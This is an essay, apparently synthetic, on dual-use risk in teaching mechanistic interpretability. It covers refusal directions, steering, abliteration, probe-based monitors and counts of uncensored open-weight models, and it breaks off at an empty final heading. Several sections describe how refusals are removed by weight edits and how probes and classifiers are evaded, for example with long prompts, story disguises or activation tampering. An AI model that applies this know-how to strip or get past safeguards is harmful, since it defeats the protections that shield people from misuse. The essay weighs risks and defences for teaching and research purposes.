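# Teaching interpretability without teaching jailbreaks: dual-use risk and course design

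## Refusal training, open weights and looking inside a model

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, which researchers examine and alter to learn how the model produces its outputs. The models here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but not the computations that a model learns through it. Researchers hope to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, predict what they will do in new situations, and correct them by changing their internal computations.

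Some interpretability methods can be used to remove a model's safeguards as well as to study them. Companies train their chat models to decline requests that look harmful, and a researcher who can find the internal cause of that behaviour is also well placed to switch it off. Anyone who teaches the subject faces the same problem.

### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next in trillions of fragments of text. According to evidence reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers, then letting it write its own and rewarding the better ones. In the most common version, human raters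 judge the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour, since people make mistakes and like to hear agreement.

A model learns refusal, the behaviour of declining requests it judges harmful, in the second round of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains this behaviour. OpenAI first trains the model on prompts paired with ideal answers, which include refusals wherever company policy rules out a request. It then uses reinforcement learning, which under the older method rewarded the model for refusing exactly when it should.

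Refusal training treats every request as either fine or forbidden, which makes the model's behavior brittle. Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a request for technical information phrased as an engineering question, but refused to give the same information when the wording hinted at harmful intent.

OpenAI's replacement, which it built into GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the request. One score between 0 and 1 measures how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, another measures how helpful it is, and the reward is the product of the two. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a partial answer or a refusal that points to a safe alternative can still get a substantial one. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT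 traffic. The newer method made answers safer when the request's purpose could have been either innocent or harmful, and did about as well as the old one on openly malicious requests. A model trained this way has less of a clear yes-or-no behaviour to study, which probably matters to teachers.

### What the training leaves in place

A model that refuses to explain something seems to retain most of the underlying knowledge. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training. They gave each model a true statement, such as one about a city and its country, and then a false one. They copied the model's intermediate numbers from the first run into the second, one position at a time, to find which copies flipped its verdict from false to true. Those positions show where the model holds the fact. For one widely used 8-billion-parameter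 model, the maps of these positions from before and after post-training correlated at above 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. The internal pattern that tracks whether a statement is true also barely changed, although the pattern that tracks refusal was different after post-training.

But Du and colleagues also found that post-training added new ways of representing facts, so it does more than change a model's style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, discusses the "shallow alignment" hypothesis, which holds that some post-training changes refusals more readily than knowledge and reasoning. The survey concludes that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models but does not show that training changes only style. A model that has stopped refusing may also still recognise that a request is harmful, as *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, so recognising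 harm seems to be separate from acting on that recognition.

So post-training changes a model's outputs more than the information stored in its weights. Someone who removes the refusals gets access to whatever the model learned in pretraining, which may be a lot or very little depending on the model. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific domains seems to produce more durable safeguards, but filtering aimed at simple tendencies such as refusal does not.

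### Models behind a service and models anyone can download

How much it matters when a model stops refusing depends on what other safeguards are in place. A company that offers its model as a service keeps the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model processes text, on its own machines. It can screen what users type and what the model writes back, watch for patterns of misuse, and close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends combining such measures because each of them sometimes fails. The company can also withdraw an update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outsiders found that a new version of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

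An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer may ship filters with it, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Users can also retrain it privately on their own hardware. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the companies behind these models don't know how people are using them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights in August 2025, and Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but they can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

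People can also talk hosted models out of their refusals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that many users will lack the skill or the motive to strip safeguards from an open model. The report's concern is the determined minority, and that concern grows as models become more capable. The report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, cites researchers who say that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

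Open weights also have benefits. Groups that cannot afford to train a large model can adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Open weights are nearly essential for interpretability, because to read a model's internal numbers a student needs either a copy of the model or a company willing to expose them, and few companies are. Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. But this also means that students learn on the kind of model whose refusals are easiest to remove.

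### Reading a model and changing it

Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while processing a text. Sharkey and colleagues describe a network as a series of steps that each transform the activations a little, eventually producing an output. At each step, the model has a long list of numbers for every fragment of the text. In the two small models that Srivastav studied in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), each list contains 2,048 numbers.

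Patterns across such a list are often meaningful, even though no single number in it means much. Just as a list of two numbers can mark a point on a map, a list of 2,048 marks a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Activations from English sentences tend to lie in a different region of that space from activations from Chinese ones. The arrow from one region towards the other is a direction, which is a pattern in the activations that tracks one concept or behaviour and can be treated as a vector. Srivastav estimated such directions from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences for each pair of languages.

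A direction in a model's activations can be read or changed. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations without changing the model. A probe for language works well, as expected from earlier research showing that the language of a text is easy to recover from activations. But a probe's success shows only that the information is present. A speedometer needle tracks a car's speed accurately, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster. A direction could likewise track a concept without affecting what the model does, and the only way to find out is to change the activations along that direction and see whether the model's behavior changes.

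Pushing is intervention, and it comes in two main forms. Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Srivastav gave one of the models English prompts, which it normally answered without a single Chinese character, and steered it towards Chinese. In one comparison 99.4% of the characters it then produced were Chinese. A random change of exactly the same size brought the share to only 2.7%. That control carries much of the argument, since a large enough shove in any direction might disturb a model, and the experiment had to show that this particular direction was special. (In the smaller of the two models random changes did cause some drift between languages, so the contrast is less clean there.)

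Ablation means removing a component or direction to test whether a behaviour depends on it. When Srivastav removed the language direction at one particular stage of the computation, the share of Chinese in answers to Chinese prompts fell from 89% to about 18%, and the model drifted back to English. Removing it at many other stages changed nothing. Ablation complements steering, which shows that the direction is enough to produce a behaviour but not whether the behaviour needs it.

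Interventions can also do damage. The models started repeating themselves when they were steered too hard or in the wrong place. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) raises the possibility that steering produces the right language but pushes the activations into an unnatural state and degrades something else. A student who checks only the language of the output would miss this.

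In one example from Srivastav's work, a model that had refused a harmful request in Spanish refused in English when steered towards English. A single example is weak evidence, but it suggests that the language of an answer and the decision to refuse are separable inside the model. If so, refusal may have a direction of its own. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that it did in the models they examined.

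### Jailbreaks, dual use and marginal risk

A jailbreak is any method that makes a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Many writers use the word more narrowly. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for prompts, such as a request that someone has reworded or split into innocent-looking pieces. The broader sense is more useful for a course in interpretability, because editing a model's internals gets the same result. A company that discovers a new trick prompt can train its model against it, and the report describes a long cycle of such attacks and defenses, but the company can't retrain an altered copy of an open-weight model on someone's private computer.

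Research is dual-use when people can apply it for good and also misuse it to cause harm. Most useful knowledge is dual-use to some degree, so the label does little to help people decide what to publish or teach. A more useful measure is marginal risk, the risk a publication or lesson adds to what people could already do without it. Policy writers mostly apply the idea to the release of whole models, but it extends fairly easily to a lecture or a problem set. What people can already do changes over time, however. WXXI News reported in May 2026 that stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model used to take time and deep expertise and had become far easier within months. Other things being equal, that lowers the risk any one lesson can add. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

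### Ideas, code and harmful text

A course can pass on an idea, working code or harmful text, and people who argue about the risks of teaching do not always say which they mean. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, draws a related distinction, and *Types of Information Hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the definitions. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that creates risk even without a detailed specification. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something potent, even if it is already known.

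The claim that a model's refusals may depend on one direction is an idea. Someone who hears it knows where to look but still has most of the work to do. Working code does that work equally well for someone who doesn't understand it, so it is closer to a blueprint. The harmful text a model writes once its refusals are gone can be shared without the code or the model, since a student can paste it into a message. The risk of drawing attention to refusal is harder to classify. Students who spend three weeks of a course on refusal learn that it is worth attacking, whatever the slides leave out.

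Yuan and colleagues write that OpenAI's revised policy for its models depends on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Instructors can apply the same test to course material. A lecture on the idea probably does not lower the barrier by much, but a tested notebook might for students who could not have written it. Safe and risky material cannot be fully separated, since a student who really understands the language experiment also understands much of the reasoning behind the refusal experiment.

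People who train researchers don't think lectures are enough. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tells beginners to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research. He says a common mistake is to read papers for months before writing any code. In one of the starter exercises, the student steers a small model to sound happier and checks that its happiness ratings go up. Happiness here is a stand-in behaviour, one that students study in place of refusal so that an exercise produces no harmful output.

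Refusal is still one of the clearest examples the field has. Post-training visibly shapes it, anyone can recognise it in the first few words of an answer, and it matters more outside the classroom than a cheerful tone does. But the usual experiment starts with a set of harmful requests and, if the intervention succeeds, ends with a model that answers them. The student has then learned the idea and written the code, but has also produced harmful text.

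## Which interpretability techniques can weaken safety training

Most interpretability techniques cannot make a model answer harmful requests, because they do not change the model. Some only read its activations. Others identify which parts of the model a behaviour depends on, change activations during a run, or permanently change the weights. The potential for misuse rises roughly in that order, although someone who finds a direction by reading activations can later use it to steer the model.

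### Reading a model

Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders can't weaken a refusal on their own, because they leave the model's output unchanged, but they can show someone where to intervene. A probe tests whether the model's activations contain a particular piece of information. The logit lens feeds activations from the middle of the model straight into the final step, which turns activations into words, to show which word the model is tending towards at that point. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features match a recognisable concept, such as philosophy or refusal.

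Probes have the clearest defensive use. A company could have a second language model check every conversation for misuse, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that this could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe needs far less computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per fragment of text, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

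Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company uses a probe to screen every exchange with Claude. Suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to block the answer. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's previous system. When the company ran it in the background on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (a single strategy that works on many different queries). The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two ordinary classifiers do. On its own, however, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers.

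Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the version now used in Gemini. The probes were nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain seemed to produce fewer errors than using either one alone, although the error bars were wide.

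Google's main difficulty was making probes work on inputs unlike their training data. A basic probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long ones, while a redesigned probe missed 3%. The redesigned probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. These results suggest that Anthropic is optimistic in arguing that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its output. So does earlier work, cited by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *INSEP*, in which researchers altered a model's activations to get past such detectors without changing its behaviour.

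Smaller studies also found that probes work well on the data they tested. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes trained on synthetic conversations averaged above 0.91 on real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They performed about as well as a medium-sized language model used as a monitor. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that reads the activations behind the first few tokens of an answer. The probe scored between 0.968 and 1.000 on seven models. Halting the answer whenever it fired stopped every tested attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. The study used standard versions of that attack, so the result may not hold for new ones.

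A probe can also keep working after a model has stopped refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm. Steering along a harmfulness direction made the models more likely to answer yes. When steered along the refusal direction, they still answered no, even though this steering makes models decline ordinary requests. Retraining the models to accept harmful instructions barely affected the harmfulness signal, and a detector built on that signal performed at least as well as Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

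A detector would help a company that lets customers retrain models on its own servers. It would help much less with open-weight models, because anyone running the model can disable the detector as easily as any other filter.

### Locating a behaviour

Researchers use activation patching, which copies activations between runs, to find which parts of a computation a behaviour depends on. Du and colleagues used it to find where a model holds a fact. Patching every part of a large model takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution instead, which estimates each part's contribution from far fewer runs but is less reliable.

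*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two attribution methods by using each to pick the 1% of neurons that seemed most important for refusal. The two selections overlapped by only 3 to 6%, yet researchers could use either one to install refusal in a model. Attribution can therefore find a set of neurons that is enough to produce a behaviour without finding the only such set.

Defenders use these methods to find and repair faults. Some guard models, which are separate models that screen conversations, can misjudge whether an answer is a refusal because they rely on refusal-like wording. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), researchers located and suppressed the components behind this shortcut in five guard models. The average error rate fell from 25% to 8%, while the share of genuine refusals the guards recognised fell from 99% to 97%. Locating components can also help someone weaken safety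 training. *SafeEvo* (2026) confirms that refusals largely disappear when someone switches off the components they depend on.

### Changing a run

Researchers use steering to test whether a direction or feature is enough to produce a behaviour. Defenders can steer a model towards refusing, but someone with access to its weights can weaken its refusals by steering in the opposite direction.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, used steering defensively, to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe prompts. They found a feature linked to refusal and held it at a high value for every prompt. Refusals of unsafe prompts on one test rose from 58% to 96%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 6% to 68%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 69% to 36%,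 compared with 25% for guessing. With weaker steering, the model refused 91% of unsafe prompts, but it still refused 41% of safe ones and its MMLU score fell by 10 points.

The model's exam scores fell because it gave wrong answers, choosing option C far too often. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its exam answers. When they amplified a feature for philosophy, which is unrelated to safety, performance fell by as much or more. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering rather than from refusal in particular.

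A plain written instruction to consider safety raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts to 70%, less than steering did, but lowered the exam score by less than one point. It also did slightly better than steering against attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

*LatentGuard* (Shu, Li and Li, 2025) reports a better trade-off with a method that learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts. On one 8-billion-parameter model, needless refusals rose from 0% to 41% after the method's first round of training, and steering brought them back to 0%. The overall gain was in refusals of harmful requests, which rose from under 4% in the original model to at least 92% in every test of the final one. Shu and colleagues, who work at an AI security company, measured how fluent the answers were but not how accurate. O'Brien and colleagues' model also stayed coherent while its exam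 score collapsed, so fluency is a poor measure of how much steering harms a model's abilities.

### Changing the weights

Unlike steering, which affects a model only while it is applied, editing the weights changes the model permanently. Researchers can use permanent edits to test whether a change holds across everything a model does, but a temporary ablation is enough for most research questions. Permanently removing refusals from an open-weight model by editing its weights is popularly called abliteration. On ordinary models, it removes most refusals and leaves other abilities largely intact.

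Defenders change weights too, mostly by training models to withstand attacks on their activations. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse while randomly disabling the refusal direction, so the models had to learn to refuse without it. This cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack, including some that the training had not covered. A course on this defense would still have to include the attack, because the training simulates it.

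In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of refusals instead. Chat models usually decline with a short, stock phrase, and the researchers suspected that this uniformity makes the refusal signal concentrated and easy to isolate. They trained three models to introduce the topic, decline, and then explain why. After an attack, these models' refusal rates fell by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 70 to 80 for the ordinary versions. The attack also damaged the defended models' other abilities more, which is consistent with refusal having become more entangled with those abilities. But the defended models also received extra training on more than 4,000 harmful prompts, so the longer wording may not fully explain the results.

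In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits a model's weights to disguise the refusal signal so that an attacker has trouble finding it. The gain was about 2 points on one model, with almost no loss of general knowledge, and about 15 on another, with a greater loss.

Most of these defenses have been tested against only a few attacks, often chosen by the people who designed the defense. Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase ran a broader test of seven defenses, including their own, against five attacks on eight open models. They measured how much harm each model still produced, the quality of its answers and how much knowledge it kept. A broken model that outputs gibberish would score well on harm alone. One defense brought harm close to zero on the smallest model, but that model then refused 86% of harmless prompts.

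Six of the seven defenses each scored lower than no defense on at least two of the eight models. Truong's did so on four of the seven models for which it had scores. The exception was Brugere and colleagues' own defense, which trains a model so that its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, leaving an attacker less of a difference to find. It averaged 0.80 on their combined score, compared with 0.47 for no defense.

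The team's defense did best on a benchmark the team designed, which calls for some caution, but the team also tuned four of the competing defenses on one model, and none performed as well. A bigger limitation is that the attackers' prompts largely overlapped with those used to train the defense, and no attacker adapted to the defended model. The comparison also left out retraining attacks and the defenses by Xie and colleagues and by Abu Shairah and colleagues. The results are strong evidence that many published defenses are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the team's own defense is reliable.

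### What makes a technique easy to misuse

Access to the weights matters most, so techniques that change a model are mainly a concern for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues defend publishing their work by arguing that misusing feature steering requires the weights, and that people with the weights can already remove safeguards by retraining the model. This marginal-risk argument seems right for their method, but it doesn't settle the question for every technique, because some need much less effort than retraining.

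Abliteration needs a small set of example prompts and no retraining. It produces an ordinary model that other people can download and run without knowing how it was made. Brugere and colleagues contrast this with attacks that use sparse autoencoders, which have to run alongside the model each time and produce nothing portable. Abliteration can harm more people than these attacks because anyone can copy the modified model.

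The last factor is how concentrated the behaviour is. Someone can remove a model's refusals without damaging much else if they depend on one small part of its computation, but if they depend on many parts that also do other work, removing them makes the model less useful to the attacker. Several recent studies therefore test whether refusal is as simple as it first appeared.

### Is refusal a single direction?

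Arditi and colleagues' 2024 result suggested that refusal depends on one direction in activation space. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes refusal using cones, which are regions of that space where every direction controls refusal. It reports cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour, such as declining requests that leave out necessary information or ask for something the model cannot do. Each category had its own direction. Typical pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

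Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportions. The choice of direction changed the style of the refusal, which might cite a policy or ask for missing context. Removing the safety direction left in place 30 to 50% of the refusals unrelated to safety. But Joad and colleagues also found that removing a single, more general direction suppressed refusal across categories and models.

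Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found something similar when they compared questions a model cannot answer with requests it should not answer. They wrote 213 sets of matched prompts, each with a harmless counterpart for both kinds of refusal. The two kinds shared a large common direction. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism produces the refusal and that later stages of the computation determine the reason given. Knowledge refusals might therefore be a useful stand-in for safety refusals, since a model that stops declining questions about made-up people produces false answers rather than dangerous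 ones.

The strongest exception to the single-direction account is gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removed the model's refusals. The most obvious candidate reversed 4% of them, and another appeared to work only because it made the model's answers nonsensical.

These findings lower the risk less than one might hope. Joad and colleagues show that a simple intervention can overcome refusal even when its internal structure is complicated. Attackers have also adapted, and Brugere and colleagues describe newer methods that don't assume a single direction. The gpt-oss-20b result is more encouraging, but it concerns one model and one type of attack, and anyone with the weights can still try retraining it. The risk of a lesson on refusal directions therefore depends partly on which models students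 could apply it to, and a lesson that presents the single direction as settled fact is out of date.

For someone who has an open-weight model and wants to weaken its refusals, the techniques compare roughly as follows.

| Technique | Scientific use | Defensive use | Misuse potential and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Test whether activations contain a piece of information | Flag harmful requests cheaply | Low: they leave the model unchanged |
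| Logit lens | Show which word the model is leaning towards partway through | Inspect how an unsafe answer develops | Low: it only displays the computation |
| Sparse autoencoder features, read only | Break activations into recognisable concepts | Find features linked to unsafe behaviour | Low: they suggest where to intervene but change nothing |
| Activation patching and attribution | Find the parts a behaviour depends on | Find and repair faults in guard models | Medium: they can identify parts to switch off, but someone still has to do it |
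| Steering and temporary ablation | Test whether a direction is enough for a behaviour, or necessary to it | Strengthen refusal, or simulate attacks during training | Medium: they can weaken refusals, but the change lasts only while the extra software runs |
| Permanent weight edits | Test whether a change holds across all uses of a model | Make refusals harder to isolate and remove | High: they are cheap, need no retraining and produce a model that anyone can copy |

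## What one published finding added to the risk

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depended on a single direction in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing that direction led the models to answer requests they normally refuse, with little loss of other abilities. Later research has complicated this account of refusal, but the paper also offers a rare chance to test a forecast about marginal risk, because the researchers wrote down why they expected publication to do little harm and there are now more than two years of evidence to compare with that forecast.

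### What the researchers expected

The team first described the result in April 2024 in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers. The post gives two main reasons for thinking that disclosure would add no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that people could cheaply undo a chat model's safety training by training it further (fine-tuning it) on a small set of harmful examples. Developers had also released base versions of these models without safety training. The team hoped that the result would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and push developers towards sturdier safety training.

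Arditi and colleagues were a little more cautious in the paper that followed in June. They acknowledged that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open models, but did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing them. They put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they present the technique as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning. The same advantages could make misuse more common, but they gave this little weight in their risk assessment.

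The claim that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards was well supported. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for $0.20, overrode many of the safeguards on one of OpenAI's hosted models. Doing the same to Meta's open Llama 2 took about as much money and effort. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, a sum that would not stop someone with a serious plan to do harm.

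Readers of the original post argued about whether the method had any practical value. One doubted that people who wanted to remove refusals by whatever means worked best would choose it. Another replied that fine-tuning can be difficult and expensive, while this method could be quick and easy. The second commenter predicted what happened better than the ethics section did.

### What Nanda got wrong, by his own account

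Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later returned to the question in a comment on the post. He mentions about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The press was reporting over 6,000 in May 2026, so he probably wrote the comment before then.

Nanda recalls that the team discussed the risk at the time and that he thought publication was clearly fine. He reasoned that anyone who wanted a jailbroken model would fine-tune one, and that with open models a single such person is enough, because everyone else can download the result. He now says he was wrong and that there was real demand. He guesses that people took up the method because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because others wrote good libraries and tutorials for it. He thinks this mattered most to hobbyists with few resources.

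He still thinks jailbroken open models would have been available without the paper, and that it made no big difference to this. He hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. He says it probably did, but he doesn't know whether that awareness changed anything. He thinks the paper's effect on research outweighs all of this. It has more than 400 citations and inspired at least some work at every frontier lab, and for a while people often named it when he asked what had drawn them to interpretability.

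A supervisor has an interest in judging his own paper worth publishing. His admission about demand goes against that interest, so it deserves more weight than his reassurance about the rest, which needs outside evidence.

Some of that evidence shows that the idea was circulating before the paper appeared. Arditi and colleagues credit Nina Rimsky, a co-author, with first proposing in 2023 that someone try to extract a refusal direction. Andy Zou, whose own 2023 paper had studied directions for harmfulness, objected under the post that a demonstration from his team had already bypassed refusal in much the same way. Arditi's team replied that the demonstration covered one prompt on one model, and that their own attempts at that approach had not worked consistently. Whoever was right about credit, a second group was close enough that withholding the paper would probably have delayed the method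 by months rather than years.

### Counting the modified models

WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reported that there were none in 2023. In September 2026, NCITE still put the total at "more than 5,000", so all of these figures are best treated as approximate.

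Other studies report larger totals because they count different things. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for a broad list of words and found 8,608 repositories, the folders that hold models. The list covered every way of removing safeguards and included "roleplay", which probably also catches models built for interactive fiction. Lin, Li and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) traced how models derive from one another, which can turn up modified models that keyword searches miss. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a language model to sort 17,727 candidates and discarded 30% as false positives, but nobody checked the sorting by hand.

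| Source | Count | What it includes | Data up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated | May 2026 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Keyword matches for any removal method, copies included | September 2025 |
| Lin and colleagues | About 11,000 | Uncensored models found through links between models | 2025 |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | 3,471 originals, plus compressed copies, merged models and datasets | March 2026 |

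The 10a Labs breakdown is the most useful of these. Only 3,471 of its 12,360 repositories are originals, in which someone removed a model's safeguards. Another 8,164 are compressed copies, mostly made by other people to run on ordinary computers. That is about 2.4 copies for each original, which makes the models hard to withdraw. Hugging Face no longer hosts one account that had published 936 of the copies, but 10a Labs expects these models to survive elsewhere.

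None of these totals measures what the paper caused. People were uploading uncensored models in 2023, before anyone had heard of abliteration, and Sokhansanj's data show an early acceleration that summer, around the release of Llama 2. NCITE research cited by WXXI News found that abliterated models now outnumber those made uncensored by other methods. Some of them must be replacing fine-tuned models that the same people would otherwise have made. Nobody has measured how many, so the paper's contribution, which is the total minus those replacements, is unknown.

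### Why an easier method spread

The timing of uncensored model releases suggests that automation mattered. According to 10a Labs, removing a model's refusals took a working knowledge of its internals until November 2025, when a new program began to automate the job. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

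People who used the automated program were also less likely to stop after one model (49%) than those who used fine-tuning (69 to 75%). One account covered 72 families of models in 79 days.

The program doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for a little over half of new originals, but people made around 150 a month in other ways, well above the earlier average. Growth may already have been under way, which an average wouldn't show, and there were more open models to modify by then. Sokhansanj found that growth was fastest in the second half of 2024, just after the paper came out, but also links the jumps in the data to the release of major new models.

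Even so, the biggest jump came about a year and a half after the paper. Arditi and colleagues had published their code and a demonstration notebook along with the finding, so they gave people much more than an idea. But someone still had to understand the material and adapt it to each new model, until other people packaged that work. (How much difference it makes to withhold code is a separate question.)

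Abliteration takes less labour and skill than fine-tuning because it needs neither a collection of harmful answers nor a training run. Price alone can't explain the preference for it, since fine-tuning could cost as little as 20 cents. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in a report carried by WXXI News that removing a model's safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it.

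The method has also worked on a newer model, although Arditi and colleagues warned that their finding might not hold for larger or future ones. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried abliteration on GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026. Scores on three public tests of refusal fell from about 90% to between 2 and 12%, without a significant loss of ability. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it has a commercial interest in results like this. Anthropic also describes abliteration as one of several simple techniques that got past the model's safeguards, which supports Nanda's view that people would have found some way past them.

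### Lawmakers and paying customers

By 2026, people who did not read interpretability papers were using abliterated models. On 22 April, NCITE brought some to a closed-door session for members of the US House of Representatives. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico article reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, describes members typing their own questions about violent attacks and getting detailed answers. The organisers concealed the models' names. Politico wrote that the briefing was for all House lawmakers, but NCITE later described it as a session for the 33 members of the homeland security committee.

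NCITE's account of the April session quotes Representative Andy Ogles, who was struck by how many of the tools were available off the shelf. The centre returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations for all of Congress. Representative Don Bacon, whose district includes the centre, had not known that abliterated models existed.

The demonstrations made legislators aware of the problem, which is more or less what Arditi's team had hoped for. But they are weak evidence of danger, because a fluent answer that arrives in three seconds is alarming whatever its quality. In the comparison NCITE gave reporters, a model with safeguards refused to plan an attack and an abliterated one produced a step-by-step plan. Nobody reported whether the plan would have worked, or whether it contained anything an ordinary search would not have found.

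Companies have begun to sell access to uncensored models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj looked at a large marketplace for hosted models and found one uncensored model among 529. By the end of September 2026, a startup in Palo Alto was offering an uncensored version of GLM-5.3. Gizmodo reports that the startup markets it for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. SC Media reports that customers can use the startup's models through a web browser. They don't need to modify a model themselves or own a computer powerful enough to run a large one.

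10a Labs describes another company that commissioned an uncensored model from an independent developer and sells it alongside mainstream ones. Community members then made 73 repackaged copies of that model, so the commercial and hobbyist supplies overlap.

The operator of a hosted service can at least monitor its customers, but doesn't have to. The Palo Alto startup offers customers a moderation layer they can configure and says it is working on preventing violence. But according to SC Media, it has no robust identity checks.

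### Downloads and harm

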